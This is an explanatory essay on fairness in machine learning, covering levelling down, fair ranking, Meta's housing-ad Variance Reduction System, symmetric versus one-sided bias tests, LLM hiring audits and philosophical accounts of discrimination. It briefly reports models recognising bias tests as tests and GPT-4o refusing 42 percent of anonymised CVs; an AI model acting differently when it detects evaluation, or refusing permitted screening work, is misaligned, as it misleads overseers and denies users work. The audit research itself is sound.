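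Hu and Chen prove that a stricter fairness rule can leave the group it protects worse off in a common type of model, the support vector machine. This model draws a boundary through the data and gives a favourable decision to everyone on one side. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a favourable decision. The fairness rule they study limits the link between people's group and their distance from the boundary, on either side.

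The rule therefore depends on everyone's distance from the boundary, while welfare changes only when someone crosses it. Over some ranges, tightening the rule shifts the boundary and makes the model fit the data less well, but changes no decisions, so nobody gains. At certain points, the shift moves one person across the boundary, and if that person loses a favourable decision, their group is worse off and the other group gains nothing. Tightening the rule further can then take a favourable decision from someone in the other group.

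One outcome Pareto dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Hu and Chen conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the model with the smaller gap between groups will sometimes choose a dominated outcome. They tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. As they tightened the fairness rule, the shares of men and women who got favourable decisions rose and fell irregularly, and some models with smaller gaps were worse for everyone than models with larger ones.

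The proof shows that a fairness rule can leave the group it protects worse off, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that a favourable decision is always good for the person who gets it, although a loan can harm someone who can't repay it. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes earlier research on such delayed effects, which found that a fairness rule meant to help a protected group doesn't guarantee that the group will be better off in the long term.

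Reordering a ranking can't by itself reduce exposure for both groups, because the total is fixed. But both groups can get fewer jobs if employers dislike the new list and hire elsewhere, and both can lose exposure if the platform shows the list to fewer people.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proposes a rule that equalises the groups' welfare directly. Welfare is at least something that matters to people, but a gap in welfare, like any other gap, can close because the better-off group becomes worse off.

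### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones.

Suppose 1,000 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 600 of the Black patients and 800 of the white ones. The developers first reclassify as high-risk some of the Black patients about whom the system was least certain. This catches 100 more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Any further change would cause more false alarms than the hospital will accept, so the developers could stop at 700 and 800. But if they must equalise the detection rates, they can reclassify some white patients as low-risk until the system catches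 only 700 of their cancers too. A hundred more white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient is better off.

Common fairness methods tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's at the same time. A rule that requires equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so flagging everyone satisfies it as well as flagging nobody. Developers choose among the possible rates by accuracy, and they lose the least accuracy by changing the uncertain cases in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets and saw this pattern in both. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the detection rate for every group.

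Such losses don't show up in the usual reports, which give only the size of the gap. An auditor who reads that the gap fell from 20 points to zero can't tell whether both rates are now 80 or both are 60.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a drop for the better-off group doesn't prove levelling down, because the drop may have been necessary to help the other group. This is often true in rankings, where one group can gain exposure only if another loses it. Cancer detection is different, because finding a white patient's tumour doesn't use up anything that a Black patient needs. A ranking levels down only when the exposure or jobs that one group loses go to nobody in the other group.

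Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down mainly because it harms people for no one's benefit, but they also think it can insult the people it supposedly treats as equals. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. Black and white residents both lost the pools, but the city had made clear that it preferred no pools to shared ones. In a later case, a school denied a pregnant student a place in the National Honor Society. After she sued and won, the school district cancelled the ceremony and left the programme. People who bring discrimination claims usually want to share in a benefit, and when a court win leads to levelling down, they don't get that benefit.

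Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some exceptions. If a college spends lavishly on its leading men's teams and can't afford to do the same for women's, it may have to cut the men's budget to end an unfair advantage. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. But Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that developers can often justify a less accurate model this way. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improving the results of any group below it.

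### The egalitarian reply

A strict egalitarian can answer that equality is good in itself, so closing a gap makes things better in one respect even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen that shows the problem with relying on this principle alone. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality matters, it is better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

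Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can say that missing 300 cancers in each group is better in one respect than missing 300 in one and 200 in the other, but much worse overall. Opponents deny that it is better in any respect, because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, which philosophers call the person-affecting view. Whether this kind of levelling down has any value in itself depends largely on whether that view is right.

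Equality can also be valuable for its effects. Large inequalities may make people at the top arrogant and people at the bottom servile, and may keep them from treating one another as equal citizens. This argument is stronger for jobs and status than for tumours. If a company has always drawn its managers from one group, reducing that group's advantage could change who applies in future, even if nobody in the other group is promoted this year. But this benefit is indirect, and anyone who relies on it should be able to say who will receive it and when.

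Prioritarians avoid the problem because they care about how badly off people are, not about the gap. They give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so they would welcome the 100 additional diagnoses among Black patients and reject the 100 missed ones among white patients. A pluralist would probably make the same choices but, unlike a prioritarian, would still regret the remaining gap between 700 and 800, even if closing it would help no one.

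### Envy and the lottery

Economists have tests for dividing goods fairly that don't require equal shares. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) apply two of these tests to rankings by treating the places in a list as the goods. They call what a ranked party gets from its places its "impact". In their examples, impact is the party's exposure to each viewer multiplied by its relevance to that viewer, added up over all viewers.

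The first test, envy-freeness, is that no one would have more impact with someone else's places in the ranking than with their own. The second is that everyone should do at least as well as they would if the platform shuffled the list at random. Shuffling requires no technology, so anyone who does worse than that is worse off because of the ranking system.

Suppose two employers each see only the first candidate on their list. One employer gives Ana a relevance of 0.8 and Ben 0.3, and the other gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 0.4. The figures are from an example by Saito and Joachims.

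| Rule | Ana's exposure | Ben's exposure | Ana's impact | Ben's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance first | 2.0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Random order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Largest product of impacts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Under the proportional rule, the first employer always sees Ana, and the second sees her 30 percent of the time. An auditor who measured exposure against relevance would find nothing wrong. Ben's impact is 0.28, which is better than if the platform sorted by relevance and hid him completely, but worse than the 0.35 he would get in a lottery. He would also envy Ana, because her places would give him an impact of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.42.

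Saito and Joachims propose choosing the ranking with the largest product of everyone's impacts, called Nash welfare. The product is zero if anyone has no impact, so the rule avoids rankings that leave someone with none. Here it shows Ana to the first employer and Ben to the second. The product is 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.32, compared with 0.27 under the proportional rule. Neither candidate would want the other's place, and both do better than in the lottery. Employers lose little, since the total impact, which is also their benefit in this model, falls from 1.23 to 1.20.

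The Nash rule provably passes both tests whenever only the first place counts. When more places count, it passes them approximately if everyone in the list has enough close competitors. Simulations with 100 viewers and 50 items varied how far a few popular items dominated. When they dominated most, sorting by relevance gave 80 percent of the items at least 10 percent less impact than a random order would. The proportional rule left 40 percent of the items that badly off, and the Nash rule almost none. But the Nash rule was also less useful to viewers, especially when popularity was very uneven. An adjusted version that gives more weight to relevant items was at most about 4 percent less useful than the proportional rule and reduced envy by more than 40 percent.

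The Nash rule has another advantage when viewers are prejudiced. If both employers underrate Ben by half, his scores fall to 0.15 and 0.2. The proportional rule would then cut his exposure from 0.70 to 0.42, which adds to the harm. Under the Nash rule, halving Ben's scores halves the product for every ranking, so the best ranking is still the one that shows him to the second employer. His exposure stays the same, though he gets only half the benefit from it. The adjusted version doesn't protect him in this way, because it uses the scores as weights.

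Both tests concern individuals, so a ranking can pass them and still treat groups unequally. If Ana and Ben were typical of their sexes, women would have twice the impact of men, even though nobody would envy anyone. Ana could also complain that she is the better candidate for both employers but is shown to only one of them.

### People pushed down the list

When a rule moves one group up, some people have to move down, and group averages don't show how far. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures this by dividing a person's new rank by their rank on merit. Someone who falls from fifth to tenth has an underranking of 2. The underranking of a whole ranking is the largest value for anyone in it.

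Suppose 100 men have the highest scores, and a rule allows men to fill at most half of each block of ten places. The first 19 blocks can then hold only 95 men, so the last of the hundred can't place higher than 195th. Gorantla and colleagues prove more generally that if a group may fill at most a share α of the places, someone's underranking will be about 1/α in the worst case. A limit of one quarter can therefore push a person about four times as far down the ranking.

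In tests on German credit scores and American criminal risk scores, underranking generally increased as the researchers required more people from an underrepresented group near the top. On one dataset, though, two algorithms produced lists with the same group shares and almost the same overall usefulness, but one pushed some individuals much further down than the other. A company can therefore often limit the harm to individuals and keep the gain for the group.

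The people who move down the ranking may also belong to a group the law protects. One of the tests moved adults under 25 up, and a similar rule in hiring could push a well-qualified 58-year-old off the first page of results.

The underranking measure has two weaknesses. It treats a fall from 5th to 10th like a fall from 100th to 200th, although under the usual exposure weights the first loses 0.10 and the second 0.02. It also relies on the original order being a true ranking by merit. If prejudice had put a man fifth when he should have been tenth, moving him to tenth would count as an underranking of 2, even though it would only correct the mistake. Gorantla and colleagues acknowledge that a true ranking may be disputed or unavailable.

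### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

The European decisions on job advertisements told Meta to deal with discrimination but left the method to the company. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements was far more specific. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the settlement's terms and the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

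The comparison starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. Each group's eligible share is its share of all the advertisements shown to those people in that time. Its delivered share is its share of the showings of the housing advertisement. The system then calculates

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

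If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, and men get 40 percent of the advertisement's showings and women 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent. This is the share of showings that would have to move from women to men to remove the difference. For race, the system compares African American, Hispanic, white and other users. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

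The settlement set the share of housing advertisements that must have a low variance.

| Required share of advertisements | At least 300 showings | At least 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These targets depend on the choice of pool. Suppose an advertiser with a flat to rent wants to reach 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but the men use Facebook more and see 60 percent of all advertisements shown to the two groups. The system would then aim to show the flat's advertisement to men 60 percent of the time, although they are half the audience.

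Meta changes who sees an ad by adjusting the advertiser's bids. Whenever someone opens the app, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. An ad's chance of winning depends on the bid, the estimated likelihood that the person will respond, and the ad's quality. The system raises or lowers the bid to bring each group's share of the people who see the ad closer to its share of the people eligible to see it. Advertisers see neither the adjustments nor their effect on the price.

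A reviewer whom Meta pays, with the Justice Department's consent, checks the figures every four months. The reviewer recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but has no access to Meta's internal data or to information about costs.

### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues point out that the formula counts how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. If an advertisement for a flat is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half the showings. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is then zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have learned about the flat.

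The targets also count an advertisement with 1,000 showings the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet them while exempting its largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data, and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings. The target for race at 10 percent variance lets Meta exempt 19 percent of advertisements, which could include most of what people see. Imana and colleagues don't allege that Meta has exploited this gap, but they suggest separate targets for small and large campaigns.

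The targets also allow levelling down, because Meta can meet them by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the group that was seeing it more.

### The effect on cost and reach

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each advertisement twice, once labelled as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used six others: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, as in the college audit, but this time balanced them by race and sex. They compared 36 pairs in all, spending $20 on each advertisement over 24 hours.

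The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs for race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The variance by sex was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so there was little to correct.

But the advertisements reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. The researchers also broke down the audience by group for the hair product, which ordinarily went disproportionately to Black women. In four of the six pairs, both groups they compared saw less of the advertisement. A housing advertiser with a fixed budget would therefore probably reach fewer people.

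A group can make up a larger share of an advertisement's audience and still have fewer members who see it, if the total audience shrinks. Suppose an advertisement for a flat normally reaches 1,000 people, 40 percent of them Black. If the system raises that share to 42 percent but cuts the audience by 9.82 percent, the advertisement reaches 379 Black people instead of 400. The variance has improved, but fewer people in the group the settlement was meant to help see the advertisement. Their share would have to rise above 44 percent for more of them to see it than before.

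The experiment has some weaknesses. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. This may make the system's variance look lower than it was, but it doesn't affect the cost and reach figures. The two versions of each advertisement also went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The researchers repeated each test on three audiences to reduce this problem. The comparison also assumes that the housing label changes nothing else about delivery.

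Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but it seems much weaker there. When the hair product advertisement had no label, its audience was 60 to 65 percent Black. When it was labelled as housing, the audience was 43 to 44 percent Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42 percent. When it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, the audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. This test used only one advertisement, on three audiences, but the difference is large.

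### Splitting the budget

To test whether fairness made the higher cost unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

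If dividing the budget between groups reaches more people in every group for the same money, economists would call Meta's system dominated, at least on reach and cost. But equal spending doesn't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers couldn't divide the budget themselves, since Meta no longer lets them target by sex and most don't know their audience's race. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates of race its system already needs. The researchers compared the divided budget only with Meta's system, so they didn't establish whether it reaches as many people as an advertisement with no fairness rule.

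## Should the disadvantaged group be named in advance or found in the results?

Some tests name the disadvantaged group in advance. The analyst decides, from history or social position, that a group such as women or Black applicants is at risk, then checks only whether that group does worse. A symmetric test instead compares all the groups and calls the one with the lowest result disadvantaged. Meta's Variance Reduction System treats a shortfall for men the same as a shortfall for women, because its formula ignores the direction of each gap.

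Researchers describe even the American four-fifths rule both ways, with the disadvantaged group either named in advance or found in the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) compares a protected group's selection rate with the majority's. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares any group's rate with that of the group selected most often, as the federal guidelines do. The two versions differ only when the protected group is selected more often than the majority.

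### A bias in the unexpected direction

A hospital's software might shortlist 60 women and 40 men for nursing posts from 200 applicants of each sex, all equally qualified. A test that protects only women divides their rate of 30 percent by the men's 20 percent, and the software passes with a ratio of 1.5. A symmetric test divides the lower rate by the higher, and the software fails with a ratio of 0.67. If sex made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But a statistical test that checks only whether women do worse would find no sign of a problem.

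*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two percentages to argue that auditors should always report bias as against the group that loses, never as towards the group that gains. Legal claims and remedies belong to the people who were harmed, and the phrase "biased towards women" doesn't mention them.

They also point out that a company could game a test that checks only whether qualified women stay on the shortlist. Raising every woman's score would keep the qualified women there but also lift unqualified women above qualified men. Their own audit therefore includes unsuitable applicants and checks that changing their identity doesn't get them shortlisted.

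If an auditor has good reason to expect harm to women, and is right, a one-sided test can detect it with less data. If the hospital's software had shortlisted 42 women and 58 men, chance alone would put women at least that far behind about 3 percent of the time, and would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 6 percent of the time. With the usual limit of 5 percent, the women's loss would be statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

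Symmetric tests also raise more false alarms, because some group always comes last. Suppose a tool gives every applicant in five groups of 100 the same 20 percent chance of being shortlisted. More than 90 percent of the time, the lowest group's rate will still be less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If the auditor had named one group and one comparator beforehand, the named group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the comparator's only about 21 percent of the time. An auditor therefore needs evidence that chance doesn't explain the lowest group's position before calling that group disadvantaged. In a review of fairness evaluations of hiring tools, Wilson and colleagues found that 75 percent of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary.

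An auditor testing software often doesn't need to name the disadvantaged group in advance. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) observe that an investigator with access to an algorithm can change one feature of an applicant and see how the decision changes, which nobody can do reliably with a human manager. Running the software on the same CV with a woman's name and then a man's will show which, if either, does worse.

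### Fourteen models and one set of applicants

Some employers use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to screen CVs, and researchers have recently run many such tests on these models. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent fictitious applications to real employers. In the best-known one, from 2004, applications with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than otherwise identical applications with distinctively Black names.

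In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a later version of that experiment. They collected about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created pairs of applicants who had the same education, work history and age and differed only in name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving the applicant a phone interview. Fourteen models judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race, and thirteen judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender.

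Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. For race, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, nine models favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Released | Favoured by race | Favoured by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
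| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, by 2.12 points | Men, by 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, by 3.01 points | Women, by 0.84 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, by 1.04 points | Women, by 2.12 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, by 1.60 points | Women, by 0.67 points |

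Most of these gaps are small, and a few of the smallest are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. But Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25 percent of applicants, so its gap of 5.80 points means it accepted roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women. The men's rate is 0.79 of the women's, just under the four-fifths threshold. A test that protected only women would miss this, because it would divide the women's rate by the men's and get about 1.26. No other model in the audit fails the four-fifths rule by race or gender.

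Differences in qualifications can't explain these gaps, because the applicants in each pair were identical. But the audit used only one prompt, and the models judged applicants one at a time, whereas a ranking system has to put them in order. A yes-or-no answer can also hide differences that would matter in a ranking. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

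Gao and colleagues also report race and gender separately, so their figures could conceal a loss for a subgroup such as Black men.

### Why other audits name different losers

An earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), reached almost the opposite conclusion. It found that models preferred white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the models preferred female-associated names in only 11 percent and never preferred Black men's names to white men's.

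The audits' figures measure different things. The 85 percent is the share of comparisons that favoured white names, whatever the size of the preference. A model that preferred white names very slightly in 85 of 100 comparisons would get the same score as one that preferred them strongly in 85. The gaps Gao and colleagues measured show how many more applicants from one group would get an interview.

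The tasks were different too. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find the CVs most similar to a job description. An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it may never have had the training that teaches chatbots to avoid biased answers. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that chatbot-style models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that developers' efforts to correct bias are the cause.

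In a third large experiment, An and colleagues (2025) gave leading models more than 360,000 randomised CVs and found both patterns. In their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that Black women gained. An average for all Black applicants could therefore hide the men's loss.

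Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models. This may be partly right, but it rests on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and other evidence about that model conflicts with theirs. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. One of these was GPT-3.5, which showed the bias in every industry tested, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026). The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different CVs and questions, so a model's age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

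Which group is disadvantaged can also depend on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, how qualified an applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were about 14 percent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and the models generally rated women as more qualified. But most of the models offered women less money, though the overall pay gap was small, at under 3 cents in the dollar. An auditor who looked at hiring would therefore identify men as the disadvantaged group, while one who looked at pay would identify women.

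The wording of a job advertisement can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models that companies can run on their own computers. The models gave women lower scores when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. The job titles changed along with the words, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The researchers also stated each candidate's gender instead of suggesting it with a name, and the models may respond differently to names.

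Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names. The CVs scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names, although the gap wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3.3. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names nearly closed the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to process 42 percent of the applications, apparently because this conflicted with its safety filter.

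Women hold about 11 percent of management posts in Japan, so an auditor who chose the disadvantaged group based on the country's labour market would reasonably have named women, but would then have missed the men's lower scores.

### Audits that find no loser

Some of the newest audits find no consistent preference for any group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 base applications in each field and names that suggested white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

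Vohra and Ravikiran checked an earlier finding that, for charitable aid requests, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that were general, the disadvantaged group would depend on the format of the question. They found no such reversal. In hiring, they had enough data to rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the earlier study, but in lending and triage they had too little data to do so.

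An applicant's place in the prompt mattered at least as much as race or gender. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the model's ranking. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction when they showed four other models two CVs at a time. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically could therefore put people at one end of the alphabet at a disadvantage, and a test based on race or sex wouldn't measure that disadvantage.

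Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two groups that the constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but individual scores could differ widely. For one software job, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same qualifications. Differences like this went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average, but an applicant who received the lower score would still be worse off.

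A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The models also declared ties when applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But such an obvious test can't show how a model treats applicants who differ in other ways as well. The researchers therefore based their conclusions about ranking on disguised tests, in which the applications varied in quality.

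A model can look neutral because it can't judge qualifications. A program that gives every applicant seven out of ten has no racial or gender gap, but its scores can't be used to choose between applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. An audit that finds no disadvantaged group should also check that the model ranks qualified people above unqualified ones.

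Together, these audits make it hard to justify testing only whether one preselected group is disadvantaged. Which group is disadvantaged varies with the model, the question and the job, and nobody has shown how to predict it reliably.

### Ames v. Ohio

Until 2025, some American courts made it harder for members of majority groups to claim discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer, the Ohio Department of Youth Services, had passed her over for a promotion and later demoted her, each time giving the job to someone who was gay and less qualified. According to the law firm Dorsey, the trial court dismissed her case because she had no evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the rare one that discriminates against a majority.

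This rule resembled a one-sided test because the court presumed from a person's group how likely discrimination was and asked for more evidence when the claim went against that presumption. A minority applicant with the same evidence wouldn't have needed the extra evidence. Five federal appeals courts supported the rule or suggested something like it in their decisions, according to Seyfarth's *Supreme Court Rejects Heightened Prima Facie "Background Circumstances" Test* (2025).

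On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion held that the extra requirement fits neither the text of the employment discrimination statute nor the Court's earlier decisions. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated against Ames. Bloomberg Law's *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025) predicts that the ruling will have little effect on most cases.

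After *Ames*, a man who claims that a CV-screening model rejected him because of his sex doesn't need more evidence than a woman would. An American employer that checks only whether its software harms women or minorities could therefore overlook a valid claim. But the law firm Proskauer explains that the case concerned disparate treatment, the American term for direct discrimination. It didn't involve software or group statistics, so it doesn't settle what a rejected man would have to prove about a model's response to names.

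### Does it matter which group loses?

The law can apply the same standard of proof to everyone even if some losses are morally worse than others. Philosophers disagree about whether preferring women in a labour market that has long favoured men is the same wrong as preferring men. Claude 3 Haiku's results are a useful test of their positions.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), defines discrimination against a group as treating people worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. A group is socially salient if membership in it affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. Sex and race qualify, and eye colour normally doesn't. The definition covers men as well as women, so a model that rejects men because of their names discriminates against them. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong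 mainly because of the harm it does, and he gives more weight to harm to people who are worse off, so discrimination against men and discrimination against women may not be equally bad. On this view, an auditor should look for losses to either group but may treat one group's losses as more urgent.

But software can seriously harm a group that has no social importance. If one employer dislikes green-eyed people, they can work elsewhere. If thousands of employers use a model that marks them down, they may not find work at all, even though nobody outside the model treats them as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that this treatment is wrong without being discrimination, but then a test for discrimination wouldn't cover the harm. He could also reply that a group excluded so widely would eventually become salient, but that doesn't help the people excluded before then.

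The American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means that someone in a position of power treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning, including the history behind it, not on what the person intended. Dividing schoolchildren into two rooms is harmless if done by surname but not if done by race. A slight preference for women in office jobs probably doesn't demean men, because there is no comparable tradition of regarding men as unfit for office work. The answer could be different for a preschool, where rejecting men might express the idea that they can't be trusted with children.

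One objection to Hellman's account is that people can lose a great deal without being demeaned. A man who is refused ten jobs because of his sex has a complaint about losing the jobs, whatever the refusals express. It is also unclear what social meaning a score has when no one chose or saw it. Hellman's account doesn't require anyone to notice the insult, since she treats social meaning as a matter of interpretation rather than of anyone's reaction. But this makes the account hard to use in an audit, because reasonable people can interpret the same ranking differently.

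Another approach is to judge a practice by whether it adds to an existing disadvantage. The legal scholar Owen Fiss, in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), argued that American constitutional law should forbid government practices that worsen the position of a specially disadvantaged group, and he had mainly Black Americans in mind. If employers followed the same principle, they would have to name the groups in advance, because the results of one ranking can't show who was already badly off. A model that favoured women wouldn't add to women's disadvantage and might reduce it, so employers would have no reason under this principle to object to it. They would have a strong reason to object to the Black men's losses in An and colleagues' experiment.

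This approach explains why the same gap can do more harm to one group than to the other, but it means judging individuals by the position of their group. An unemployed man from a poor town could lose a place to a wealthy woman, and that would not count as a loss to a disadvantaged group. Its defenders can add poverty to the list of disadvantages, but then they need a way to compare a poor man's claim with a rich woman's. They also have to decide which area of life counts, since women may be disadvantaged in management and men in nursing.

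Positive action is a weak defence of a model's preference for women when nobody chose that preference. Dutch law would require weighing the preference against the inequality it might offset. Nobody did this for Claude 3 Haiku's preference, and an employer might not even know about it.

A symmetric test is compatible with all three accounts because it leaves open what to do about any loss an auditor finds. An employer who accepts Fiss's principle can decide that correcting a bias against men isn't urgent, but first needs to test whether its software has that bias.

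### People whom every system rejects

Some methods don't name groups in advance and instead look for whoever does worst. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) starts with individuals. It says a person suffers "systemic failure" if every decision-maker they deal with gives them a bad result, as when every employer rejects a job seeker.

Suppose three employers each interview half of their applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, of the people who applied to all three would get no interview. If the employers used the same software with the same criteria, they would all choose the same people, and 50 percent would get none. Bommasani and colleagues measure the problem with a ratio:

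observed share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were independent

Here the ratio is 50/12.5, or 4. Each employer interviews half of its applicants in both cases, so an audit of one employer at a time can't detect the problem.

The same measure works for groups, but the result depends on how the analyst weights them. Suppose 90 percent of applicants belong to a group that each of the three employers rejects half the time, and the other 10 percent belong to a group that each employer rejects 90 percent of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, which looks harmless, if each group is weighted by its size, but about 4.6 if only the group that does worst counts. The analyst doesn't have to name that group in advance, though the data must still divide people into groups.

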